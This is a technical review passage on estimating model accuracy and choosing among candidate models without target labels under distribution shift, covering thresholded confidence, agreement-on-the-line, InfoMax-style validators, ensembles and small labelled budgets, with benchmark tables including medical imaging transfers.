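The threshold is set so that the share of source examples with confidence above it equals source accuracy. The estimate of target accuracy is therefore source accuracy minus the fall in that share from source to target data, so the method can rank models differently from source accuracy. If model A has 94% source accuracy and its share falls by 12 points, while model B has 92% and its share falls by 5, the estimates are 82% for A and 87% for B.

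### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate can be right even for a model that partly relies on a misleading cue. In their setting, one cue always indicates the right label but varies in strength, and a second, misleading cue is right only some of the time. A linear classifier adds the two. The margin is positive when the classifier predicts the right label and negative when it predicts the wrong one, and the classifier's confidence depends only on the margin's size.

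Suppose the two features conflict in 10% of source examples, and the margins of those examples are spread evenly from −2 to 8. A fifth of these margins are negative, so the source error is 2%. When the features agree, all margins are above 4. If the threshold on the absolute margin is 1, then 2% of source examples fall below it, because a fifth of the conflicting examples have margins between −1 and 1. Half the errors are above the threshold, but an equal number of correct predictions are below it. If conflicting examples rise to 60% of the target data, with the same spread of margins, the true and estimated errors both rise to 12%.

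This balance can fail if the reliable feature also becomes weaker. If the conflicting margins run only from −2 to 0.5, 80% of the conflicting examples are errors, but only 60% are below the threshold. The true error is then 48%, but the estimate is 36%.

The method fails if the model is as confident on the target as on the source but is usually wrong on the target. In the shape-and-colour example, the colour model is 90% accurate on the source and 10% on the target. Suppose its confidence depends on how vivid the colour is, and colours are equally vivid in both domains. Then its confidence is above the threshold for 90% of target images, so its estimated accuracy is 90%. If the shape model's confidence is also unchanged, its estimate is 80%, which is correct. The developer would select the colour model, just as with source validation.

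### Agreement-on-the-line

If source and target accuracy fall on a line across models, that line can be used to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it directly requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) found that the line can often be estimated from the rate at which pairs of models make the same prediction, which requires no labels.

The developer measures how often each pair of models agrees on source inputs and on target inputs, converts both rates to the probit scale, and fits a line through the pairs. Applying this line to a candidate's source accuracy, also on the probit scale, gives its estimated target accuracy. If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.4, a source accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.4 = 0.916, which converts back to an estimated target accuracy of about 82%.

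A candidate with 93% source accuracy gets an estimated target accuracy of 78%. The method therefore estimates how far accuracy will fall. However, any line with a positive slope keeps the candidates in order of source accuracy, so the method selects the same model as source validation, even when that model is the wrong choice.

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. When the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On the later satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. When the accuracies fit a line poorly, the agreements did too. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. For models other than neural networks, such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes.

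They therefore suggest checking whether agreement follows a strong line before selecting by source accuracy. If it does, source accuracy should be a reasonable guide. The evidence for this check is empirical, and they left for later work the cases where target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises.

The check could mislead in the shape-and-colour example, where the cues conflict in 26% of source images and 74% of target images. Suppose five models follow colour in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of conflicts, and each follows colour wherever the previous one does. Neighbouring models then agree on 93.5% of source images and 81.5% of target images, and the two extremes agree on 74% and 26%. Across all ten pairs, the agreement line has a slope of 1.7 and an R² of 0.99. It gives target accuracies of about 70% for the colour model and 42% for the shape model, but the true values are 10% and 80%.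 Pairs that agree more on the source also agree more on the target, even though models that are more accurate on the source are less accurate on the target.

### The pairwise variant

The pairwise variant also uses how often each particular pair agrees on the target. For models *i* and *j*, write A for the probit of accuracy and G for the probit of agreement, with subscripts S and T for the domains. If *m* is the slope of the agreement line, then

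(A_T,i + A_T,j)/2 = G_T,ij + *m*((A_S,i + A_S,j)/2 − G_S,ij).

The right side needs no target labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and least squares finds the target accuracies that best fit all the equations. This requires at least three models.

Suppose models A, B and C have source accuracies of 95%, 94% and 93%, every pair agrees on 92% of source inputs, and the slope from a larger pool of models is 0.8. On the target, B and C agree on 80% of inputs, but A agrees with each of them on only 72%. The three equations give estimates of 70% for A, 83% for B and 82% for C. The pairwise variant therefore ranks A last, although the single line with an intercept of −0.4 would rank it first.

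The reversal is correct if A's unusual predictions are mistakes. But if B and C share a mistake that A avoids, the variant penalises the best model for disagreeing with the others.

### Errors in the early tests

In its original tests, average thresholded confidence was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On new versions of the ImageNet test set and other natural shifts of ImageNet, its average error was 0.8 points, compared with about 6 for difference of confidences. Its error was much larger when the target's classes contained kinds of animals or objects absent from the training data, averaging 11.4 points on one collection of living things and 18.3 on one of objects.

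Baek and colleagues later compared it with both versions of their own method. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

| Target | Thresholded confidence | Single line | Pairwise variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 test set | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| New ImageNet test set | 1.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| Later satellite images | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 2.97 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
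| Wildlife at new camera locations | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 11.93 | 8.31 | 5.47 |

The agreement methods were more accurate on most of these targets, partly because thresholded confidence did poorly for weak models. The last two rows are the ones where agreement did not follow a strong linear trend, so a developer would at least have had a warning.

The models can all be checkpoints from a single training run. With only these checkpoints, the pairwise variant's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on the new ImageNet test set. Those errors are about as large as the differences in accuracy between candidate checkpoints in early stopping.

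Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained weights tend to produce models that make the same mistakes. When they do, the models' agreement falls less than their accuracy under shift, and the method overestimates target accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of making such runs differ. For classifiers trained on the features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the accuracy estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy when each run had a different random output layer, and by 37.0% when only the order of the training data differed.

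The method also worked on language tasks when the models had different output layers and were fine-tuned from several base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. When the questions moved from Wikipedia articles to Reddit posts, the single-line estimate was off by 3.5% of the true score, compared with 19.1% for thresholded confidence. The comparison excluded shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. Agreement did not reliably predict the accuracy of pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

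### Whether a small error means a good choice

An average error of a point or two can lead a developer to pick the worse of two close candidates, because the choice depends on the difference between their estimates. Suppose each estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, which corresponds to an average absolute error of 1.6. If the errors are independent and one candidate is truly a point better, its estimate will be higher only 64% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 87%.

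Errors in estimated accuracy are more likely to cancel when comparing one model across several targets than when comparing several models on one target. An overconfident model's estimates may be too high on every target and still rank the targets correctly. But if one candidate model is more overconfident than another, the comparison between them is biased.

Deng, Tu and colleagues tested these two tasks separately in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025). Thresholded confidence accounted for 90% of the variation in a fixed model's accuracy across damaged versions of CIFAR-10, averaged over three models. Its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.22 when they used it to rank 65 models on CIFAR-10 with severe noise. It ranked models well on most other targets from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 on the six ImageNet targets. The average was 0.55 on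 three more realistic shifts, including new hospitals and camera locations. A version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to the top candidates fell further, from 0.92 on ImageNet to 0.39 on these shifts.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a broader test of ten methods, with 1,444 models on 29 target datasets. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and true accuracy for selected targets.

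| Target | Thresholded confidence | Agreement-on-the-line |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Online comments | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TerraIncognita wildlife cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Thresholded confidence had a correlation above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, and agreement-on-the-line did on 20. These high correlations may not be an improvement over source validation, which also ranks models almost perfectly on the new ImageNet test set. Selecting by agreement would tend to favour the worse models on Camelyon17, where a developer most needs an alternative to source accuracy.

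Yu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes explain the failures on targets that contain only the group on which models do worst, such as the X-rays. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, models learn to associate blond hair with women and may confidently classify a blond man as not blond. A narrow target is not enough by itself to cause the failure. When the researchers ranked models on single classes from PACS, which had no such association, thresholded confidence had correlations of 0.74 to 0.88.

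Low estimation error and good ranking do not always go together. In the original tests, thresholded confidence had an average error of 1.6 points on product reviews and 7.1 on online comments. In the 2025 benchmark, its rank correlation was slightly lower on the reviews (0.75) than on the comments (0.81). The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Average thresholded confidence is most useful for ranking when the shift makes inputs harder to recognise and the candidates differ in how accurate they remain on such inputs. It is a weak basis for choosing between repeated training runs or neighbouring checkpoints, because their true accuracies often differ by less than the error in its estimates. The single agreement line is better suited to deciding whether any candidate is accurate enough to use.

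### Checking against an outside model

Both methods depend on the candidates' own predictions, so they can miss a mistake that every candidate makes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a model such as CLIP, which was trained on much broader data. They rescale its confidence to match the candidate's as closely as possible on the target inputs. They then average the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and score each input by how well the candidate's probabilities match this average. A threshold set on source data turns the scores into an accuracy estimate, as in average thresholded confidence.

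Across 18 groups of image datasets, the new method's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for average thresholded confidence and 6.7 for the best earlier method. The new method was best on six of the 18 groups. Its error rose to 8.1 points when random predictions replaced CLIP's, so most of its advantage over average thresholded confidence came from the information in CLIP's predictions.

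Thresholded confidence did far worse here than in its original tests on some of the same shifts. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, its accuracy estimates were off by about 12 points instead of 3. Part of the difference may be that the newer test included checkpoints from different stages of training, since the method is less accurate for weak models. Errors measured on fully trained networks are therefore not a reliable guide for a developer comparing checkpoints.

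Li and colleagues measured estimation error, not the quality of the resulting model choices. An outside model could help expose a confident mistake that the candidates share, but only if it does not make the same mistake.

### Confidence in language models

Most recent work on language models is about predicting which of a single model's answers are right. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that the average log-probability of the words in an answer predicted correctness at least as well as trained predictors on familiar kinds of question, and substantially better when the kind of question changed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence without labels and tested the method on new languages and subjects. The method had the lowest average calibration error among those that generate only one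 answer per question. Better calibration should improve accuracy estimates, but neither result shows that confidence can identify the best of several models.

Thresholds may also transfer to new data for one model family but not for another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds on one multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, and applied them to another, ARC Challenge. The thresholds for the Qwen and Gemma models accepted no answers on ARC Challenge. These thresholds were meant to limit the error rate among accepted answers, a stricter purpose than estimating accuracy. But if what a threshold implies about accuracy changes more for some models than for others, ranking models by the share of answers above it can give the wrong order.

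## Ranking candidates by their predictions on unlabelled target data

A developer can also rank candidates by patterns in their predictions on target inputs, without estimating each candidate's accuracy. Most of these target-based validators favour models that make confident predictions and use all the classes. They often rank one algorithm's checkpoints roughly correctly, but are much less reliable for choosing between algorithms. In a large medical study from August 2026, none of them selected better models on average than source validation did.

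### What the scores measure

Suppose a model gives an input the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_C for *C* classes. The entropy of this prediction is H(*p*) = −Σ*p*_c log₂ *p*_c. With two classes, the entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each class 50%.

The simplest target-based validator averages the entropy of each candidate's predictions over all target inputs and selects the candidate with the lowest average. It assumes that each class forms its own group of inputs, with few inputs in between. A model whose decision boundary cuts through a group will make uncertain predictions on many inputs, which raises its average entropy.

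However, a model can also reach low entropy by predicting the same class every time. InfoMax corrects for this by rewarding variety as well as confidence:

InfoMax = H(p̄) − mean H(*p*),

where p̄ is the average of the predictions over all target inputs. The first term is highest when the model uses every class equally often.

The nuclear-norm score also combines confidence and variety. It is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which has one row per input and one column per class. The sum increases when predictions are confident, because the rows are longer, and when they cover different classes, because the rows point in different directions.

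The class-confusion score measures how much a model divides its probability between classes. For each pair of classes, including each class paired with itself, it multiplies the two probabilities on every input and adds up the products, giving confident predictions more weight. The score is the average share of each class's total that comes from pairing it with other classes, and a lower score is better.

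The table compares four hypothetical candidates on 100 target inputs, 50 from each of two classes. Each candidate gives its predicted class the same probability on every input.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Mean entropy (low is good) | InfoMax (high is good) | Nuclear norm (high is good) | Class confusion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, 95% confident | 100% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 13.4 | 0.10 |
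| Always wrong, 95% confident | 0% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 13.4 | 0.10 |
| Always right, 70% confident | 100% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| Always predicts class 1, 99% confident | 50% | 0.08 | 0.00 | 9.9 | 0.50 |

Mean entropy selects the candidate that always predicts class 1. The other three scores avoid that mistake, but they rate the candidate that is always wrong as highly as the best one.

Soft neighbourhood density uses the model's features instead of its class probabilities. It measures the similarity between every pair of target inputs, turns each input's similarities into a probability distribution with a softmax, and averages the entropies of these distributions. A high score means each input has many close neighbours, as it would in a well-clustered set. If 100 inputs form two tight clusters of 50, each input has 49 near neighbours and the score is about log₂ 49 = 5.6. But if the model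 puts all 100 inputs in one cluster, the score rises to log₂ 99 = 6.6, even though the model cannot separate the classes.

### Right and wrong labels can get the same score

The main weakness of these scores is that they can't detect swapped labels, as the second row of the table shows. Swapping the two labels throughout doesn't change the confidence or variety of the predictions, so InfoMax stays the same while accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. With ten classes, all of the roughly 3.6 million ways to assign the labels to ten groups of inputs get the same InfoMax score. Training on source labels usually prevents a complete swap, but a model may still swap two classes that look alike after the shift.

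InfoMax can also mislead when some classes are rare. In AIBL, one of the brain-scan collections in the medical study, 78 of 555 people have Alzheimer's disease. A perfect, fully confident classifier would have an InfoMax score of 0.59 on this collection. A classifier that confidently labelled half of the people as having Alzheimer's would score 1, even though about 200 of those diagnoses must be wrong.

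Reverse validation uses true source labels to evaluate a model adapted to the target. The model's predictions serve as target labels for a second model, which is adapted from the target back to the source and checked against the true source labels. This doubles the training, and errors in the two models can cancel. If the first model swaps cats and dogs in the target data and the second swaps them back, the second model still gets the source labels right, so the check doesn't reveal the first model's error.

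### The 2021 test

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) compared the claims in published adaptation papers with the papers' code. Eleven of the papers with public code named a validator, but only two of these used the same one in the code. In six papers, the stated validator was reverse validation or a form of importance weighting, but the code for five of these selected models using target labels.

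They then tested three validators on 11 transfers between image domains, using 1.36 million records, each with a model's validation score, source accuracy and target accuracy. None of the validators' scores correlated well with target accuracy. Soft neighbourhood density seemed to be inversely related to it, so they also tried reversing that score.

They also tried first discarding models with less than 98% of the source accuracy of an unadapted model. The table shows the average target accuracy of the selected models. The oracle values differ slightly because each validator had its own training runs.

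| Validator | All models | After the source filter | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 68.2% | 68.7% | 82.6% |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 3.1% | 67.5% | 82.4% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 3.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| Soft neighbourhood density, reversed | 44.2% | 63.8% | 82.2% |

The filter raised the accuracy of the models selected by Deep Embedded Validation from chance level, but barely changed the average for InfoMax. Soft neighbourhood density selected a model at chance level on all 11 transfers, with or without the filter, as expected if it favours models that put every target input in one cluster.

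These losses were larger than most differences between adaptation algorithms. On Office-Home, the best algorithm beat DANN, an older standard method, by 4.1 points under oracle selection, whereas selecting with InfoMax lost about 14 points on average over the 11 transfers.

The 98% threshold came from the source accuracy of the models that did best on the target, so a developer could not have derived it without target labels. A strict filter also works only if the model that does best on the target is nearly the best on the source, so it would discard the shape model in the shape-and-colour example.

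### Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024

In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) tested 15 validators on 21 transfers. They trained six adaptation algorithms with ten hyperparameter settings each and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They split the target inputs into three separate parts, one each for adapting the models, scoring them and measuring their accuracy.

The best validator was V-measure, which nobody had tried for this purpose. It compares a model's predicted classes with the groups that a clustering algorithm finds in the target features. The table shows results for selecting models within each algorithm, averaged over algorithms and transfers.

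| Validator | Rank correlation | Target accuracy of selected models |
|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.65 | 66.3% |
| Source validation | 0.50 | 65.5% |
| InfoMax | 0.36 | 64.5% |
| Nuclear norm | 0.35 | 64.3% |
| Mean entropy | 0.30 | 62.1% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | −0.15 | 34.5% |
| Oracle selection | – | 69.9% |

V-measure beat source validation by less than a point, and most other target-based scores did worse than source validation. An unadapted model chosen by source validation reached 63.5%, and the adapted checkpoint chosen by the best validator was only 2.8 points higher. The choice of checkpoint matters because adaptation often does harm. Depending on the algorithm, only 15% to 48% of adapted checkpoints beat the unadapted model.

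Ericsson and colleagues selected better models with the leading validators when they scored candidates on target inputs held out from adaptation. A developer with few target inputs therefore has to divide them between adapting the models and choosing one.

Two benchmarks from 2024 extended this work. SKADA-Bench covered other types of data besides images, but concentrated on adaptation methods that do not train deep networks. Hu and colleagues used different validators to select models trained with the same algorithm, then combined those models' predictions. Xiong and colleagues point out that these studies mainly compared checkpoints of a single algorithm, whereas a developer usually has to choose the algorithm too.

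### Eleven medical transfers

The August 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues included that choice. It covers five transfers between collections of brain scans (to detect Alzheimer's disease), four between collections of chest X-rays (pneumonia) and two between types of retinal image (glaucoma). They used ten adaptation algorithms, but one was only for brain scans and another only for chest X-rays, so each transfer had eight or nine. The 13 validators were source validation, three forms of importance weighting and nine target-based scores.

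The table shows the balanced accuracy of the model selected from all algorithms together. Guessing gives 50%. "Best validator" is whichever of the 13 validators did best on that transfer, which a developer could not know without target labels. The ensemble combines many selected models.

| Transfer | Source validation | InfoMax | Best validator | Ensemble | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 84.4% | 83.2% | 85.7% | 89.0% | 93.2% |
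| Brain, ADNI-1 to ADNI-3 | 83.5% | 70.6% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| Brain, ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 | 78.2% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Brain, ADNI-2 to ADNI-3 | 81.7% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Brain, ADNI-1 and 2 to AIBL | 84.0% | 81.6% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 93.8% |
| Chest, RSNA to Child CXR | 75.3% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 89.7% |
| Chest, Child CXR to RSNA | 72.2% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
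| Chest, LDD to CRD | 79.3% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| Chest, CRD to LDD | 54.7% | 57.4% | 74.9% | 55.1% | 82.9% |
| Retina, SLO to OCT | 55.2% | 45.3% | 60.1% | 63.2% | 65.6% |
| Retina, OCT to SLO | 57.6% | 49.7% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Average | 73.3% | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 84.5% |

No validator was best on more than three transfers. A developer has to commit to one in advance, so the averages for fixed validators are more realistic than the 78.2% in the table:

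| Validator, used on every transfer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep Embedded Validation, normalised | 74.2% |
| Source validation | 73.3% |
| ClassAMI | 73.2% |
| Class confusion | 71.8% |
| InfoMax | 71.5% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 69.9% |
| Nuclear norm | 67.4% |
| Mean entropy | 54.1% |

ClassAMI, like V-measure, compares predicted classes with clusters. Mean entropy did about as well as guessing on most transfers, probably because it favoured models that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis.

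Without adaptation, source validation selected models that averaged 73.8%. Only normalised Deep Embedded Validation beat that figure, and its lead of 0.4 points is far smaller than the variation between repeats. Adaptation produced better models, raising the oracle average from 79.9% to 84.5%, although part of that rise may come from having more candidates. But a developer who adapted models with every algorithm and then used one validator to choose among them would have gained almost nothing.

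The brain-scan results also fit the concern about rare classes. On the two targets where 41% and 48% of people have Alzheimer's disease, InfoMax selected slightly better models than source validation did (82.6% against 81.3%). On the three transfers to targets where only 14% to 16% of people have the disease, the models InfoMax selected averaged 77.9%, against 83.1% for source validation. This evidence is weak because one transfer, ADNI-1 to ADNI-3, accounts for most of that difference.

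Xiong and colleagues repeated the transfer from RSNA to Child CXR with three other network architectures. The gap between the best validator and the oracle was 10.6 points with the original network and between 6.1 and 8.3 with the others.

### Correlations within and across algorithms

Validators were often informative for comparing checkpoints of the same algorithm. InfoMax had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with target accuracy across the transfers for checkpoints of AD2A, the brain-scan algorithm. The correlation was only 0.20 for ATDOC, which trains on its own guesses at the target labels.

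A correlation could also switch sign when only the algorithm or only the transfer changed. On the transfer from OCT to SLO, the nuclear-norm score had a correlation of 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. For checkpoints trained with MMD, ClassAMI had a correlation of 0.53 on one brain-scan transfer and −0.51 on a retinal one.

Correlations were even weaker across checkpoints from different algorithms. On the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, source validation had a correlation of 0.57 across checkpoints from one algorithm and −0.04 across checkpoints from all nine. Most validators had weak or negative correlations across algorithms on most transfers.

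Part of this collapse arises because Xiong and colleagues measured the correlation across algorithms using only the ten checkpoints per algorithm that the validator scored highest. This removes the obviously poor checkpoints, which are the easiest to rank, so the correlation would probably have fallen even if the validator compared algorithms fairly. The restriction is still sensible, because a developer has to choose among high-scoring candidates.

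### When training has already optimised the score

Several validators began as training objectives, and some adaptation algorithms still train on them. BNM raises the nuclear norm of a model's target predictions, and MCC reduces their class confusion. A validator's score is less informative for a model that was trained to improve it. If a model gives the wrong class a probability of 60%, training it to be more confident can push that probability towards 100%, which improves the score but leaves the prediction wrong. After enough training, good and bad checkpoints can all have high scores, and the remaining differences may mostly reflect how strongly each run optimised the objective.

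The medical results give some support to this explanation. The table shows the accuracy of the models selected within each of five algorithms, averaged over the eleven transfers. DANN and CDAN train features that a second network cannot use to distinguish the domains, and MMD reduces the distance between the two domains' feature distributions.

| Training algorithm | Selected by source validation | Selected by InfoMax |
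|---|---|---|
| DANN | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| CDAN | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| MMD | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| BNM | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| MCC | 74.5% | 71.2% |

InfoMax did better than source validation for DANN and CDAN, but worse for BNM and MCC, whose objectives, like InfoMax, reward confident and varied predictions. This similarity can't fully explain the worse results, because InfoMax also did worse for MMD, which has no such objective.

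A validator can also be biased towards the algorithm that optimises it. On the transfer from ADNI-2 to ADNI-1, the models that the class-confusion score selected from all nine algorithms had an average accuracy of 73.6%. This average and the standard deviation match those for its selections from MCC models alone, so it apparently selected an MCC model every time. When restricted to any one of the other eight algorithms, the same score selected models with average accuracies between 75.4% and 83.9%. On the transfer from OCT to SLO, its selections from all nine algorithms again matched its MCC result, with 54.0% accuracy, while its selections from DANN models had 66.3% accuracy.

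Ericsson and colleagues found a more extreme case with TENT, which adapts a trained model to each new batch of inputs by minimising entropy. On Office-Home, selecting by lowest entropy gave 2.4% accuracy, even though the candidates included the unadapted model, which had 57.0%. On artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, TENT with the same selection rule reached 83.2%, close to the oracle's 84.8%. Success on artificial damage therefore did not predict how well the method would do on a more realistic shift.

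A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a validator that differs from the training objective. Including an unadapted model among the candidates is also safer, although the TENT result shows that a poor validator may not select it.

### Combining several validators

Since no single validator was reliable, Xiong and colleagues also combined them. Each validator selected one checkpoint from every algorithm, and the ensemble averaged the predictions of all these models. The ensemble beat the best validator on eight of the eleven transfers, without using target labels. It averaged 78.0%, 3.8 points higher than the best fixed validator.

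The ensemble failed on the transfer from CRD to LDD, where it scored 55.1% and the oracle scored 82.9%. For two of the nine algorithms, 10 of the 13 validators selected models with less than 50% accuracy. Many of the selected models probably shared the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. On the other ten transfers, the ensemble averaged 80.3%.

To avoid running many networks on every new image, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use a similar ensemble only to choose a single model:

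1. Each validator nominates one checkpoint from every algorithm.
2. The average of the nominated models' predictions gives each target input a reference label.
3. Each candidate's score is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the reference, calculated separately for each reference class and then averaged over classes.

For example, suppose the reference labels 80 people healthy and 20 ill. A candidate that agrees with the reference on 76 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 has a score of (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5%. The developer uses the candidate with the highest score.

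On seven of the medical transfers, this method selected models with an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best fixed validator and 90.8% for the oracle. It beat every individual validator on five of the seven. Much of the gain came from agreement, since the selected models still averaged 83.0% when the reference was the average of every checkpoint, with no validators involved. When each validator instead nominated one model from all the algorithms together, the average fell to 81.7%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that validators then nominate mainly models trained on objectives like their own, which makes the reference less diverse.

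The ensemble in the August study averaged 85.6% on the same seven transfers, although one of them used a different network. Choosing a single model therefore lowered accuracy by about a point but made predictions require much less computation. The seven transfers do not include CRD to LDD. The reference depends on the same kind of nominations as the ensemble, so on that transfer the method would probably have favoured a model that shared the ensemble's mistakes.

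### Learning to rank models from other languages

A developer can use domains with labels to learn which patterns indicate a good model, instead of assuming them. In *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Chen and Ritter (2020) did this for the multilingual setting where Keung and colleagues had found English validation unreliable. Chen and Ritter assumed that the target language has no labels but that a few other languages, called pivots, have small labelled sets.

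They fine-tuned mBERT on English 240 times for each task, with 12 hyperparameter settings and 20 seeds per setting. They used 120 of the models to train a scoring network, 60 to develop the method and 60 to test it. For each model *m* and language *l*, the network receives two inputs. One is the average of the vectors that the model produces for unlabelled sentences in that language. The other is a vector describing the language's grammar and other properties. From these it calculates a score *s*(*m*, *l*), and the probability that model *i* is better than model *j* in language *l* is

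1/(1 + exp(*s*(*j*, *l*) − *s*(*i*, *l*))).

If the two models score 2.0 and 0.9, the first has a 75% chance of being better. Labelled pivot data show which model in each pair is better, and training adjusts the network to give those outcomes high probability. For a new language, the developer scores the models using only unlabelled text and selects the one with the highest score.

The table shows the average improvement over English validation, in accuracy points for part-of-speech tagging and in points of F1 (which combines precision and recall) for the other tasks. The second column uses labelled data from the pivot language most similar to the target language.

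| Task | Validation on a similar language | Learned selection | Validation on the target language (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Question answering | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Relations between entities | −0.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Roles in events | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Names, four major languages | −0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Names, eight low-resource languages | 1.4 | 4.7 | 7.1 |

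Learned selection achieved most of the oracle's improvement on most tasks. Results varied widely for the low-resource languages, which were absent from mBERT's pretraining data. The score rose from 28.2 to 43.7 for Maori but fell from 61.4 to 61.1 for Ilocano. For the low-resource languages, the network trained on 40 pivots and did not use the language vector.

The pivot labels may be more useful for training the models than for choosing among them. In a second experiment on parts of speech, Chen and Ritter added data from five pivot languages to the fine-tuning. On ten other languages, this raised the average accuracy of the model chosen by English validation from 84.0% to 88.5%. Learned selection improved accuracy on the same ten languages by 0.7 points when the models were fine-tuned only on English, but by at most 0.3 points when the pivot data was included.

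The learned ranking also assumes that a pattern means the same thing in the new language as in the pivots. Across tasks, a pattern's meaning can reverse. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) measured how similar a model's internal representations are for translations of the same sentence. For classification, greater similarity went with better results in other languages, because a sentence and its translation need the same label. For writing tasks, it went with worse results, because the model has to produce different words in each language and may answer in the wrong language. On two writing datasets, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest similarity raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, by an average of 4.1 points over source validation. This method needs translated sentences but no examples of the task in the target language.

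## What a few target labels add

With a few dozen labelled target examples, a developer can compare candidates directly on the target, without assuming anything about the shift. In the August 2026 medical study, selecting with 25 labelled brain scans, or with 5% of the target validation set for the other datasets, gave better models on average than any validator did. But a sample this small cannot separate candidates that perform similarly. Labelling only the examples on which the candidates' predictions differ makes each label more useful.

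### The labelling experiment

Xiong and colleagues labelled a random part of each target validation set and selected the candidate with the highest accuracy on that part. For brain scans, where these sets hold about 100 people, they tried budgets of 5 to 25 scans. For chest X-rays and retinal images, they tried 1% to 5% of each set. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the selected models, averaged over ten random draws per budget and over the transfers of each kind.

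| Selection | Brain (5 transfers) | Chest (4) | Retina (2) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 82.4% | 70.4% | 56.4% | 73.3% |
| Best validator for each transfer | 85.2% | 77.8% | 61.4% | 78.2% |
| Ensemble, no target labels | 87.6% | 72.7% | 64.8% | 78.0% |
| 5 scans, or 1% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 59.7% | 74.8% |
| 10 scans, or 2% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| 15 scans, or 3% | 82.7% | 80.2% | 62.2% | 78.0% |
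| 20 scans, or 4% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 62.9% | 78.7% |
| 25 scans, or 5% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 63.5% | 79.5% |
| Oracle selection | 92.5% | 83.6% | 66.5% | 84.5% |

The smallest budget of target labels did slightly better than the best fixed validator (74.2%) but worse than the best validator for each transfer, which a developer could not have identified without target labels.

Five labelled brain scans were too few to be useful for choosing a model. A model with 80% accuracy gets all five right 33% of the time, so hundreds of the more than 1,000 candidates would tie for first place. Choosing by source validation worked better than choosing with five or ten labelled scans.

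Labels helped most on the chest X-ray transfer from CRD to LDD, where source validation and the ensemble both failed, scoring about 55%. Labelling 1% of the validation set (fewer than 100 images) led to a model with 77.1% accuracy. On the other ten transfers, the largest labelling budget gave an average accuracy of 79.4%, about a point below the ensemble. A developer could therefore build the ensemble and use the labels to check it. With 100 random labels, an accuracy estimate near 55% has a standard error of about five points, small enough to reveal a failure like the one on CRD to LDD.

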